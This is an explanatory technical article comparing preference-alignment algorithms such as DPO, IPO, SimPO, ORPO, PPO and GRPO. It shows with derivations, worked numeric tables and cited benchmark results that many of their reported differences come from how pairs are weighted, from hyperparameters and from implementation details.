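# When rival alignment algorithms differ mainly in weighting and implementation details

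## What an alignment algorithm is made of

*ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) introduced a training method of the same name and compared it with the established method, DPO, on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which another model judges the answers. It reported that a small language model won 6.35% of its comparisons when trained with ORPO and 0.78% when trained with DPO. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on a larger model, using the same preparatory training for both and tuning each one. ORPO scored 24.1% and DPO 23.4%, a gap smaller than the error on either number.

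Alignment algorithms such as ORPO and DPO adjust a language model after its initial training so that its answers better fit human preferences or score higher on some other measure of quality. Researchers have published many of them since DPO appeared in 2023. DPO and its variants learn directly from recorded comparisons between answers. PPO and GRPO are forms of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and is adjusted according to their scores. Other methods apply both approaches to diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise step by step. Many of these algorithms pursue the same goal or closely related ones but differ in how strongly each example counts, in their settings and in their code, so working out which part produced a reported gain requires knowing what the parts are.

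### From comparisons to a goal

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to assign higher probability to example answers. For a prompt x and an example answer y, the loss is −log π(y | x), where π is the policy. The policy is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt.

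The SFT loss has no term that penalizes bad answers. When Hong and colleagues fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on only the preferred answers from a dialogue dataset, the probability of the rejected answers rose too. Preference training adds the missing contrast by using preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two answers, and a record of which answer a person or another model preferred.

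To turn pairs into numbers, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every answer a hidden reward r and sets the chance that answer 1 beats answer 2 at

σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two answers with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has about a 73% chance of being preferred, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has about an 88% chance. The reward model is a network, often the SFT model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. It is fitted to the recorded pairs by minimising −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected). This loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change it. DPO relies on this property.

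With a reward in hand, the shared goal of nearly all these methods is to find the policy that maximises

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The reference model π_ref is a frozen model, usually the one training started from. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π / π_ref) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers and grows as those probabilities diverge. The coefficient β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy producing the kinds of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from collapsing onto a handful of high-scoring ones.

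This problem has an exact solution, which Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, derives in a few lines. Put the KL term inside the average, flip the sign and divide by β. The task is now to minimise the average of log[π / (π_ref · e^(r/β))] over the policy's answers. The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because it does not sum to one, so divide it by its sum over all answers, Z. What remains is the KL divergence between π and that normalised distribution, minus log Z, which the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two distributions coincide. So the best policy is

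π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Each answer's new probability is its reference probability multiplied by the exponential of its reward divided by beta, then normalised. An example with three possible answers is enough to show how this works.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × e^reward | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 | Optimum, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
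| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.26 |

At β = 1, the optimal policy has an expected reward of 1.35 and a KL penalty of 0.32, for a net value of 1.03. The reference policy has a net value of 0.70. A policy that always gives answer C has a reward of 2 but a KL penalty of 1.61, for a net value of 0.39.

Solving the formula for the reward gives r = β log(π_opt / π_ref) + β log Z. For A, B and C the log ratios are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, which are the original rewards shifted down by 1.03. A common shift doesn't change Bradley–Terry probabilities, so Rafailov and colleagues could drop Z, which nobody can compute over all possible texts, and replace the reward model with β log(π / π_ref), called the implicit reward. The margin is the implicit reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one,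 and the DPO loss is −log σ(margin). Methods like this, which train on preference data without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning, are called direct alignment algorithms.

### Supervised learning with weights

PPO and GRPO approach the optimum by trial and error, but their updates resemble SFT's. SFT moves the model's parameters along ∇log π(y | x), the direction that makes answer y more likely. The policy gradient, the basic tool of reinforcement learning for language models, uses the same direction with two changes: the policy itself generates the answer, and the step is multiplied by a number that measures how good the answer was. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* bases its whole treatment of these algorithms on that product. SFT is then a special case, and *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) treats it as a policy gradient on a fixed dataset where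 the number is always 1.

The raw reward makes a poor multiplier. In the example above, no reward is negative, so the update would never directly lower any answer's probability. The usual fix is to subtract a baseline, such as the average reward. The result, called the advantage, is the weight a sampled answer gets in the update. Under the reference model the average reward is 0.7, so A, B and C have advantages of −0.7, 0.3 and 1.3. Subtracting a baseline leaves the gradient unchanged on average and makes it less noisy. PPO trains a second network to predict the baseline token by token. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

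Including the KL penalty changes the multiplier to r − β log(π / π_ref). At the optimum for β = 1, this equals 1.03 for all three answers. Every advantage is then zero and the updates cancel, so trial and error settles on the same policy as the algebra.

Generating answers takes a lot of compute, so in practice each batch is reused for several updates. After the first update, the policy differs from the one that produced the samples, which makes the data slightly off-policy. To correct for this, the advantage is multiplied by the importance ratio, which is the probability of an output under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it.

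Ratios far from one can cause destructively large steps, which clipping limits. With a clipping range of 0.2, a token with positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio passes 1.2, and a token with negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below 0.8. Otherwise, PPO takes an ordinary policy-gradient step. Clipping has no effect on the first update of each batch because every ratio is then exactly one.

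*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, lined these methods up by where their answers come from and what multiplies the gradient. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, carried the exercise through a large part of the literature. In their notation each method is a sum of ∇log π over tokens, with a different coefficient in front:

| Method | Source of the answers | Coefficient |
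|---|---|---|
| SFT | Fixed examples | 1 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Samples from the SFT model | 1 if correct, 0 if not |
| REINFORCE (the plain policy gradient) | Current policy | Reward |
| PPO | Recent policy | Importance ratio × advantage, or 0 if clipped |
| DPO | Fixed preference pairs | Positive for the preferred answer, equally negative for the rejected one; larger when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly |

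The table makes the algorithms look slightly more alike than they are. Training with a coefficient of 1 on someone else's text leads to different results than using the same coefficient on the model's own text, because only the model's own samples change as it improves.

### The layers of a method

A published method has several layers, and its name usually refers to only one or two of them. The objective is what a perfect optimiser would maximise, for instance reward minus the KL penalty. The weighting sets how much each pair, prompt or token counts. The estimator turns a finite batch into an approximate gradient, and includes the choice of what generates the answers, which baseline to subtract and where to clip. These layers can overlap. GRPO's division by the standard deviation, for example, is a weighting even though it looks like routine normalisation. Lambert points out that it favours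 questions on which nearly all the sampled answers are right or nearly all are wrong.

An alignment algorithm also has hyperparameters: beta, the learning rate, the batch size, and the number of passes over the data. The tuning budget, or how many settings the researchers tried before reporting a result, belongs here too, although it isn't part of any algorithm. Gorbatovski and colleagues warn that some codebases use "beta" for the weight on one term of the loss, which is different from the beta that scales an implicit reward.

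The code layer consists of implementation details, which are choices that researchers make in the code or an appendix but don't present as part of the algorithm. For example, PPO for language models commonly averages its loss over the length of the answer. According to Lambert, this averaging comes from common practice and is not part of the formal derivation. Such choices can determine which algorithm performs better. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists advantage normalisation, large batches and a slowly updated reference model among the things PPO needed to perform at its best.

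Data is the last layer, and it includes the model that training starts from. In the ORPO paper, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with ORPO scored 11.33% on AlpacaEval 2, 0.34 points above Zephyr β, a DPO-trained model built on the same base. Hong and colleagues then repeated the run with the same configuration on a cleaned version of the preference data, and the score rose to 12.20%, a gain more than twice the margin over Zephyr β. The standard errors are nearly a full point, so neither difference is firm.

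### Three senses of "the same"

Claims that two algorithms are "really the same" are common, and they can mean quite different things.

The weakest sense in which two methods can be the same is *same optimum*, meaning that both reach the same policy given unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any policy. By the derivation above, DPO shares an optimum with reinforcement learning against a reward model fitted to the same comparisons, though their individual updates need not be similar.

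For each preference pair, any loss that depends only on the margin moves the parameters along ∇log π(preferred) − ∇log π(rejected), so these losses can differ only in the size of the step. They can still have different optima, because one loss may be lowest at a fixed margin while another keeps falling as the margin grows. The step sizes also act as weights when the steps are summed over a batch, so changing them can change the direction of the overall update. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of their method with the weights removed could make the language model degenerate.

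Two methods are the *same after renaming*, in the strict sense, if changing the value of a hyperparameter in one turns it into the other. A trivial case is doubling both beta and every reward, which leaves the optimum unchanged because it depends only on their quotient. Lambert works through a less obvious case, RLOO and Dr. GRPO. RLOO, a variant of REINFORCE, scores each answer against the average of the other answers in its group. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, scores it against the average of the whole group and skips GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If one of four answers is correct with reward 1 and the other three are wrong with reward 0, RLOO gives advantages of 1 and −1/3, while Dr. GRPO gives 0.75 and −0.25. RLOO's advantages are 4/3 as large in both cases, and for groups of size G the ratio is always G/(G − 1). If everything else in the two methods matches, changing the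 learning rate compensates for this difference.

### Why a shared optimum does not mean equal results

"Unlimited data and a flexible enough model" is a demanding assumption. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) examines it by comparing DPO with the two-stage method of training a reward model and then applying reinforcement learning, generally known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

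They first assumed unlimited data and restricted the models. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy network cannot represent the best policy, RLHF still finds the best policy available and DPO may not. DPO minimises errors in predicting comparisons, while reinforcement learning maximises reward minus penalty, and when no available policy does both perfectly, the two methods compromise differently. If instead the policy network can represent the best policy but the reward model cannot represent the true reward, DPO reaches the optimum and RLHF can miss it. When both models are too limited, neither method is better in general. Such mismatches are common. OpenAI's early RLHF work, for example, paired a reward model of 6 billion parameters with a policy of 175 billion. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) finds the same asymmetry using error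 bounds. RLHF retains the error from a reward outside its model class, whereas DPO's bound shrinks with more data, provided beta also shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size.

Limited data create a second gap between the two methods. Shi and colleagues constructed a task in which the reward could depend on d features but depends on only k of them. With n samples, DPO's estimation error is at least of order d/n, while a reward model fitted under a constraint that exploits the sparsity has an error of roughly k log d / n. If five of 1,000 features matter, the numerators are 1,000 and about 35, ignoring constants. The construction proves that the gap can exist, but not how large it is for neural reward models, which nobody fits under such a constraint. Shi and colleagues also note that even when the two methods share a solution, they approach it by different paths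 and at different speeds. This matters because training always stops before convergence.

DPO can fail when the preference data have poor coverage. Suppose the dataset compares only A and B from the earlier example, and never C. The DPO loss then depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's. The optimal policy (0.18, 0.29, 0.53) and a policy of about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05) therefore have the same loss, and the data don't determine which one training reaches. Xu and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the reference policy splits evenly between two answers and never produces a third, and the data contain a single comparison. A policy that puts probability 0.9 on the third answer can still minimise the DPO loss. Reinforcement learning with the KL penalty cannot reach that policy, because its optimum multiplies the third answer's reference probability, which is zero.

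Real language models never assign exactly zero probability to a response, so that example is extreme, but the effect also occurs in a milder form. In a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses, Xu and colleagues found that DPO raised the probability of responses absent from the preference data, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO, which samples its own responses and applies the KL penalty to them, kept such responses rare.

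## How DPO variants weight preference pairs

DPO can drift on answers outside its data because its loss contains only the two answers in each pair. What training does with those two answers depends on the margin between their implicit rewards, β log(π / π_ref). Call the preferred answer y_w and the rejected one y_l, and write ρ for the gap between their log ratios:

ρ = log[π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)] − log[π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)].

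The margin is then βρ, the predicted chance that the preferred answer wins is σ(βρ), and the DPO loss is −log σ(βρ). In principle, replacing a reward model with the implicit reward loses no generality, because Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, β log(π / π_ref) can represent every reward function up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. Such a shift doesn't change the best policy.

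The gradient of the loss is

−β · σ(−βρ) · [∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l)].

A gradient descent step along the bracketed term raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ(−βρ) is the pair's weight, which equals the probability, under the implicit reward, that the rejected answer wins. Training normally starts from the reference model, where ρ is zero, so every pair starts with a weight of one half. The weight falls as the policy learns to favor the preferred answer and rises toward one if the policy shifts toward the rejected one.

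With β at 0.1, a gap of 20 gives a weight of 0.12 and a gap of −20 gives 0.88. Small changes per token can produce gaps this large, because log probabilities add up over tokens. If both answers have 200 tokens, a gap of 20 arises when each token of the preferred answer becomes about 5% more likely and each token of the rejected one about 5% less likely.

### One loss, several curves

Predicting which of two answers won is a yes-or-no classification problem, and statisticians have many losses for those. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses this to put several alignment methods into one formula. It replaces −log σ with a general function f that slopes downward at zero, so the loss becomes f(βρ). By the chain rule, the direction stays the same for every f, and the weight is the steepness of f at the current margin. The logistic loss gives DPO, the squared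 loss gives IPO (identity preference optimization), and the hinge loss, used in support vector machines, gives a version of SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration). The last three losses in the table had no counterpart among alignment methods when Tang and colleagues listed them.

| Loss | Formula | Weight at ρ = −20 | Weight at ρ = 0 | Weight at ρ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (logistic) | log(1 + e^(−βρ)) | 1.76 | 1 | 0.24 |
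| IPO (squared) | (ρ − 1/(2β))² | 5 | 1 | −3 |
| SLiC (hinge) | max(0, 1 − βρ) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − βρ)² | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Exponential | e^(−βρ) | 7.39 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Savage | 1 / (1 + e^(βρ))² | 0.74 | 1 | 0.10 |

The methods differ most on pairs the policy has already learned. The weights here are for β = 0.1, relative to each loss's weight at a gap of zero. At a gap of 20, DPO still pushes the two answers further apart at a quarter of its initial strength, and its weight never reaches zero. The hinge loss gives a pair zero weight once the gap passes 10. IPO has a target gap of 5 and reverses direction beyond it. At a gap of 20, it lowers the preferred answer's probability and raises the rejected one's, three times as strongly as it did the opposite at a gap of zero.

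The Savage loss is unusual in giving less weight to pairs the policy gets badly wrong than to pairs it is undecided about. This helps if those pairs are mislabelled. It also means that the Savage loss isn't convex, although Tang and colleagues present the losses in their family as convex.

Beta values for the squared loss are comparable only between implementations that write the loss in the same form. Tang and colleagues write IPO as (βρ − 1)², which gives weights of 3, 1 and −1 instead of 5, 1 and −3. Halving beta in the original form produces theirs, up to a constant factor that the learning rate can offset. But if two codebases both set beta to 0.1, the one using the original form would aim at a gap of 5 and the one using Tang and colleagues' form would aim at a gap of 10.

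The original SLiC, which preceded the loss in the hinge row, had no reference model and included an SFT term. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), a later refinement divided the policy's probabilities by the reference model's, which turned the loss into a hinge version of DPO. A single weight per pair cannot describe the original SLiC, because the SFT term makes it weight the two answers differently. The gradients in *3D-Properties* (2024) show that while the hinge is active, it raises the preferred answer with strength 1 + η, where η is the coefficient of the SFT term, and lowers the rejected one with strength 1. Once the pair is far enough apart, it stops lowering the rejected answer but keeps raising the preferred one with strength η.

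Losses in this family can move a policy in the same direction but to different end points. Suppose many raters compare the same two answers and all agree. With β = 0.1, IPO settles at a gap of 5 and the hinge loss reaches zero at 10, while DPO's gap grows without limit. If only 80% prefer the first answer, the best gap is 13.9 for DPO and 3 for IPO. It is still 10 for the hinge loss, because that optimum depends on which answer the majority prefers and not on the size of the majority. Tang and colleagues prove that, for a given f, minimising f(βρ) gives the same policy as fitting a reward model with f and then solving the KL-regularised problem exactly. This doesn't make different losses equivalent, because a different f gives a different reward model.

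In one example of unanimous preferences, with three answers and a uniform reference model, the first answer always beats the second and both always beat the third. DPO pushes the first answer's probability towards one whatever the value of beta, while the hinge and squared losses stop pushing earlier. Real raters seldom agree so completely, and Tang and colleagues expect DPO's logistic loss to behave reasonably in practice.

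The choice of f matters little near the start of training, when gaps are small, because any smooth f is then approximately a linear term plus a quadratic term, which makes the loss a form of IPO. The linear term rewards larger gaps and the quadratic term penalises them. Their relative size depends on the ratio of f's second derivative at zero to its first, which is 1/2 for the logistic loss and 1 for the squared loss. In Tang and colleagues' notation, DPO therefore needs about twice IPO's beta for the same strength of regularisation.

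Their experiments roughly support this. They trained summarisation models with each loss over a wide range of betas, for 20,000 steps, and judged the results with an 11-billion-parameter preference model. Win rates first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model, and all the losses produced similar curves with similar peaks. The squared and truncated quadratic losses did best at a beta of about 1, and most of the others at about 10. In a second evaluation, on 2,000 summaries with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge, the losses again performed about equally, and beta mattered more than the choice of loss. A comparison of two of these losses at the same beta mostly measures the effect of different regularisation strengths.

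The differences in the table also shrink at the betas that work best on chat data. Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned beta on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and settled on 0.003 for DPO and 0.001 for IPO. At those values, a gap of −20 or 20 changes either loss's weight by at most 4%. Even at a gap of 200, the weights are similar, at 0.71 for DPO and 0.60 for IPO.

In these losses, the parabola penalises ρ² on the answers in the dataset, which is not quite the KL penalty of the shared goal. Tang and colleagues show that the gradient of the KL divergence has the same form as the gradient of this penalty, but is averaged over the policy's own samples. In their summarisation runs, the two quantities moved together while the policy stayed close to the reference model, but no longer did once it had drifted away.

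### What the reference model contributes

The reference model is frozen, so its two probabilities for each pair are constants. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) therefore writes DPO, IPO and SLiC as functions of a single variable, the policy's log ratio log[π(y_w) / π(y_l)]. The reference model only shifts this variable by a fixed amount for each pair, which changes the pair's weight.

Cho, in *Continued musing on DPO*, a blog post, proposes giving this shift a coefficient of its own. His version of the margin is

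β log[π(y_w) / π(y_l)] − c log[π_ref(y_w) / π_ref(y_l)],

and ordinary DPO sets c equal to β. His reason is that a reference model can be more or less peaked without changing its ranking of answers. Raising all its probabilities to a power and renormalising leaves the order intact but stretches every log ratio, and with c tied to β, the stretch passes straight into the weights.

The coefficient c determines which pairs the policy learns from first. For example, a policy with β = 0.1 might start training on two pairs, one where the reference model gives the right answer a log probability 20 higher than the wrong answer, and one where it gives the right answer a log probability 20 lower.

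| Value of c | Weight if the reference model is right | Weight if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 (DPO) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

Without the reference term, training concentrates on pairs that the policy ranks incorrectly. With a large c, it concentrates on pairs that the reference model already ranks correctly, which Cho calls a weird way to regularise. He also suggests that ordinary DPO learns very little at the start. That is true for the hinge loss in his analysis, which has no constant and is exactly zero when the policy equals the reference model, but not for the logistic loss, whose weight at that point is half its maximum.

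Cho is right, though, that DPO can treat a pair as learned while the policy still ranks it wrongly. If the reference model favours the wrong answer by 20 in log probability and training has reduced this to 10, ρ is 10 and the weight has fallen from 0.50 to 0.27. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found in *SimPO* that, after DPO training, the preferred answer had the higher average log probability per token in only about half of the training pairs.

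Other variants also shift the margin. ODPO, as *AMaPO* (2025) describes it, scores both answers with an external reward model and subtracts the difference from the margin, so a pair with a clear winner keeps a high weight for longer. R-DPO adds a multiple of the difference in length to the margin, so a pair whose preferred answer is longer starts with a lower weight, as if the model had already partly learned it. Both leave the direction of each pair's update unchanged.

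### Reweighting pairs on purpose

*Uni-DPO* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each preference pair's loss by explicit weights. DPO and SimPO give every pair the same coefficient in the loss, but a pair's weight in DPO's gradient already depends on its margin. The paper's claim that both methods treat all pairs equally is therefore true only of the loss coefficients. Uni-DPO makes the weight depend more steeply on the margin and adds information that DPO lacks.

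Peng and colleagues add a quality score S for each answer, which comes from human annotators, a strong proprietary model or a reward model. The quality weight is σ(η(S_w − S_l)), with η fixed at 0.7, so pairs with close scores get less weight than pairs with a clear winner. The second weight depends on how well the policy already handles the pair. For this they first tried the focal loss from object detection, which multiplies the DPO loss by σ(−βρ) raised to a power. With a power of 3, the gradient weights at margins βρ of −2, 0 and 2, relative to the weight at 0, are 5.8, 1 and 0.004, compared with 1.76, 1 and 0.24 for DPO.

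Training with this weight was unstable. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the reference model's term in the margin, which forces the policy to widen gaps that were already wide. In the final version, they divide log probabilities by answer length and replace the reference model's term with one constant threshold for all pairs. They also add an SFT-like term for high-quality preferred answers that are less likely under the policy than under the reference model.

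On AlpacaEval 2, a Llama 3 8B base model had a length-adjusted win rate of 15.5% with DPO, 19.4% with SimPO and 23.8% with Uni-DPO. The instruction-tuned version scored 43.7%, 44.7% and 47.2%, in the same order. On eight mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 51.6 with DPO, 53.7 with SimPO and 56.8 with Uni-DPO.

The ablations show where the first of these gains came from. Removing the quality weight lowered the base model's score from 23.8% to 19.7%, and removing the performance weight lowered it to 22.1%. Removing length normalisation lowered it to 5.2%, slightly below the model's score before any preference training, but lowered the instruction-tuned model's score by only 0.2 points. The two weights therefore add about two to four points each, and part of that gain depends on scores that DPO and SimPO never receive. The base model depended most on length normalisation,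 which is not a weight on pairs.

The results are also sensitive to settings. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 technical queries, Uni-DPO scored 23.9% with the base model and SimPO 23.4%. Peng and colleagues report Arena-Hard scores for eight values of the power in the performance weight, and only one beats SimPO.

### Length normalisation and odds ratios

SimPO (simple preference optimization) drops the reference model and scores an answer by its average log probability per token. Its loss is

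−log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l) − γ ),

where |y| is the number of tokens and γ is a target margin. Meng and colleagues give two reasons for the change. The average log probability is close to what guides text generation, where no reference model takes part, and leaving out the reference model saves memory and compute. Length normalisation was essential to the method: without it, the trained model wrote longer and worse answers. They reported gains over DPO of up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 on Arena-Hard.

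The weight behaves much like DPO's. With β = 2 and γ = 1, values within or at the edge of the ranges that Meng and colleagues recommend, it is 0.73 when the two averages are equal, 0.50 when the preferred answer leads by 0.5 per token and 0.27 when it leads by 1. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) objects that this weighting keeps widening the lead in pairs the model already orders correctly, which makes the model more confident whether or not the answer is factually grounded. The paper says the widening stops at a lead of γ/β, here 0.5, but the weight at that point is still 0.50 and falls gradually as the lead grows.

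SimPO divides each answer's log probability by its length, which changes the direction of the update. In DPO each token's log probability has a coefficient of the same size, so a rejected answer of 400 tokens contributes four times as many terms as a preferred answer of 100. In SimPO the two answers contribute equally. Reweighting pairs can't turn one update into the other, because a pair's weight scales both answers by the same factor.

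Dropping the reference model is a subtler change. For one pair at a single training step, it only removes a shift and so changes the pair's weight. Over a whole run, however, nothing in the loss keeps the policy close to the model that training started from, and the derivation from the KL-regularised objective no longer applies. Meng and colleagues rely instead on a small learning rate, varied data and the tendency of large models to keep what they know, and they report that the KL divergence stayed low in practice.

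Gorbatovski and colleagues note that SimPO can be seen as having a uniform reference model, one that gives every token the same probability. This works only because SimPO divides each answer's log probability by its length. A uniform model's average log probability per token is the same for all answers, so it cancels when two answers are compared. Without the division, a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens would leave a term of about 11.8 times beta for every token by which the answers differ in length.

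ORPO and ASFT (aligned supervised fine-tuning) score answers by their odds. Let p be the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, so that log p is the average that SimPO uses, and let o = log[p / (1 − p)] be the log odds. The two losses are

ORPO: −log p_w − λ log σ(o_w − o_l)

ASFT: −log p_w − λ [log σ(o_w) + log σ(−o_l)].

The first term in each is the SFT loss, and λ sets the strength of the preference term. Applying σ to the log odds gives back p, so ASFT's preference term is simply −log p_w − log(1 − p_l). It already contains the SFT loss, which the full formula therefore counts 1 + λ times. ORPO's preference term, written out the same way, is

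−log p_w − log(1 − p_l) + log[ p_w(1 − p_l) + p_l(1 − p_w) ].

The first two terms make up ASFT's loss. The last bracket is the probability that exactly one of two independent events with probabilities p_w and p_l happens. Since it cannot exceed one, its logarithm cannot be positive, so ORPO's loss is never larger than ASFT's. A low ASFT loss therefore guarantees a low ORPO loss, but not vice versa.

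For p_w = 0.4 and p_l = 0.3, ASFT's preference term is 1.27 and ORPO's is 0.50. ASFT raises log p_w with strength 1 and lowers log p_l with strength 0.43. ORPO does so with strengths 0.65 and 0.56, because the extra term cancels part of the SFT component. Gorbatovski and colleagues concluded that the separate SFT term might be redundant. They replaced it with an SFT stage before preference training and multiplied the log odds by a beta, which the original methods lack, so that they could train all the methods with the same procedure.

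Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, connect ORPO to SimPO. When the preferred answer has the higher average log probability, ORPO's preference term is approximately

−log σ( (log p_w − log p_l) / (1 − p_l) ).

This is a length-normalised DPO loss without a reference model, in which beta varies from pair to pair and equals 1/(1 − p_l). It is 1.43 when p_l is 0.3 and 2.5 when p_l is 0.6. ORPO thus already used length normalisation, one of SimPO's main ideas, and Zhao and colleagues say that the connection had gone unnoticed in the literature.

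### Taking the variants apart

Zhao and colleagues sorted the differences among ten DPO-style methods into seven components. Three have come up already: length normalisation, the curve f, and the SFT term. Two more are a constant margin, like SimPO's γ, and the choice of reference model. The sixth, contextual scaling, comes from MallowsPO. It multiplies each margin by a number based on how uncertain the reference model is about the answers, which in effect gives each pair its own beta. The seventh, rejection sampling, changes the data instead of the loss by selecting answers so that they resemble samples from the best policy.

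They then added the components to DPO one at a time, training an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B model for three epochs. The figures below are percentage-point changes in AlpacaEval 2 win rate, averaged over two judges and over the raw and length-controlled rates.

| Component | Added to DPO | Added to DPO with length normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Length normalisation | +1.76 | |
| Mixed reference | +0.04 | +1.59 |
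| Contextual scaling | +0.16 | +0.35 |
| Rejection sampling | +0.09 | −0.93 |
| Constant margin | −0.74 | −0.51 |
| IPO's squared loss | −1.21 | |
| SFT term | | −2.26 |

Standard errors were about 0.8 points for the length-controlled win rate and 1.5 for the raw one, so most of these changes could be noise. The components also interact, even though they appear in separate parts of the formula. The mixed reference adds almost nothing to plain DPO but adds 1.6 points to DPO with length normalisation.

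The mixed reference came out of a puzzle about SimPO. A constant margin helps SimPO, but it did not help DPO. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the margin does the job of a missing reference model, as if SimPO compared the policy with an imaginary model that prefers the right answer by the same amount in every pair. They then blend the imaginary model with the real one:

margin = β Δ − αβ Δ_ref − (1 − α)γ,

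where Δ and Δ_ref are the length-normalised log-probability differences under the policy and the reference model. Setting α to 0 gives SimPO, and setting it to 1 gives DPO with length normalisation. The coefficient αβ plays the same part as Cho's c. An intermediate α performed better than either end.

RainbowPO combines length normalisation, the mixed reference and contextual scaling. Its length-controlled win rate was 51.7%, against 41.9% for the DPO baseline. About one percentage point of the gain came from adjusting the learning-rate warm-up, which is not specific to any algorithm. Zhao and colleagues also tuned each component's hyperparameters as they added it, so the finished method received more tuning than the baseline. In a separate comparison, they tuned DPO further and its win rate rose to 43.7%. This was three quarters of the gain from adding length normalisation to the baseline,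 which raised the win rate to 44.3%, though further tuning might have improved the length-normalised version too.

### Scoring each answer separately

DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO's preference term all depend on a difference between two scores. Pointwise losses score the preferred and the rejected answer in separate terms. Gorbatovski and colleagues place four methods in this group: ASFT, NCA (noise contrastive alignment), APO-Zero (a form of anchored preference optimization) and Cal-DPO (calibrated DPO). With r = log(π / π_ref) for each answer, the last three have these losses:

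| Method | Loss | Effect on the preferred answer |
|---|---|---|
| NCA | −log σ(βr_w) − ½ log σ(−βr_w) − ½ log σ(−βr_l) | Rises until βr_w = 0.69, falls beyond it |
| APO-Zero | −σ(βr_w) + σ(βr_l) | Always rises, fastest at r_w = 0 |
| Cal-DPO | −log σ(r_w − r_l) + (r_w − 1/(2β))² + (r_l + 1/(2β))² | Moves to about r_w = 1/(2β) |

Cal-DPO is a hybrid. Its first term is DPO's loss with beta set to one, and its two squared terms tie each answer's score to a fixed value. *Cal-DPO* (2024) presents the squared terms as an addition that would work equally well with IPO or SLiC. Like DPO, all three methods raise preferred answers and lower rejected ones, at least at the start. But each pair has two weights that can vary independently, which gives these losses a sensitivity that pairwise losses lack.

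A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the two answers to a prompt, so it doesn't change if both scores rise by the same amount. Its derivatives with respect to the preferred answer's score, o_w, and the rejected answer's score, o_l, are therefore equal and opposite, and they sum to zero for every pair. For a pointwise loss, the sum is generally not zero. Gorbatovski and colleagues derive it for ASFT as σ(o_w) − 1 + σ(o_l). If the scores are 1 and −1, the sum is zero. If they are 3 and 1, the difference is still 2 and the ranking is still correct, but the sum is 0.68, so the loss would fall if both scores fell together. If they are −1 and −3, the sum is −0.68, and the loss would fall if both rose. ASFT therefore trains the general level of the scores for each prompt as well as their order.

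A pairwise loss depends only on the relative likelihood of the two answers, so it can improve while both become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster. Whether this is a defect depends on what else training needs. Peng and colleagues added their SFT-like term to Uni-DPO because DPO can lower the probability of preferred answers in this way. A pointwise loss acts on each answer's probability directly.

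Gorbatovski and colleagues hypothesize that pointwise losses use part of the model's limited capacity to remove differences between prompts in the average score of their answers, even for pairs already in the right order, which leaves less capacity for correcting pairs in the wrong order. This would help explain why pairwise losses performed better in some of their equally tuned comparisons. The algebra shows only that pointwise losses pull on the average score for each prompt. It doesn't show how far a language model can shift that average, because the model's parameters may not allow all the scores for one prompt to move together without changing anything else.

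## What remains of DPO variants' gains after equal tuning

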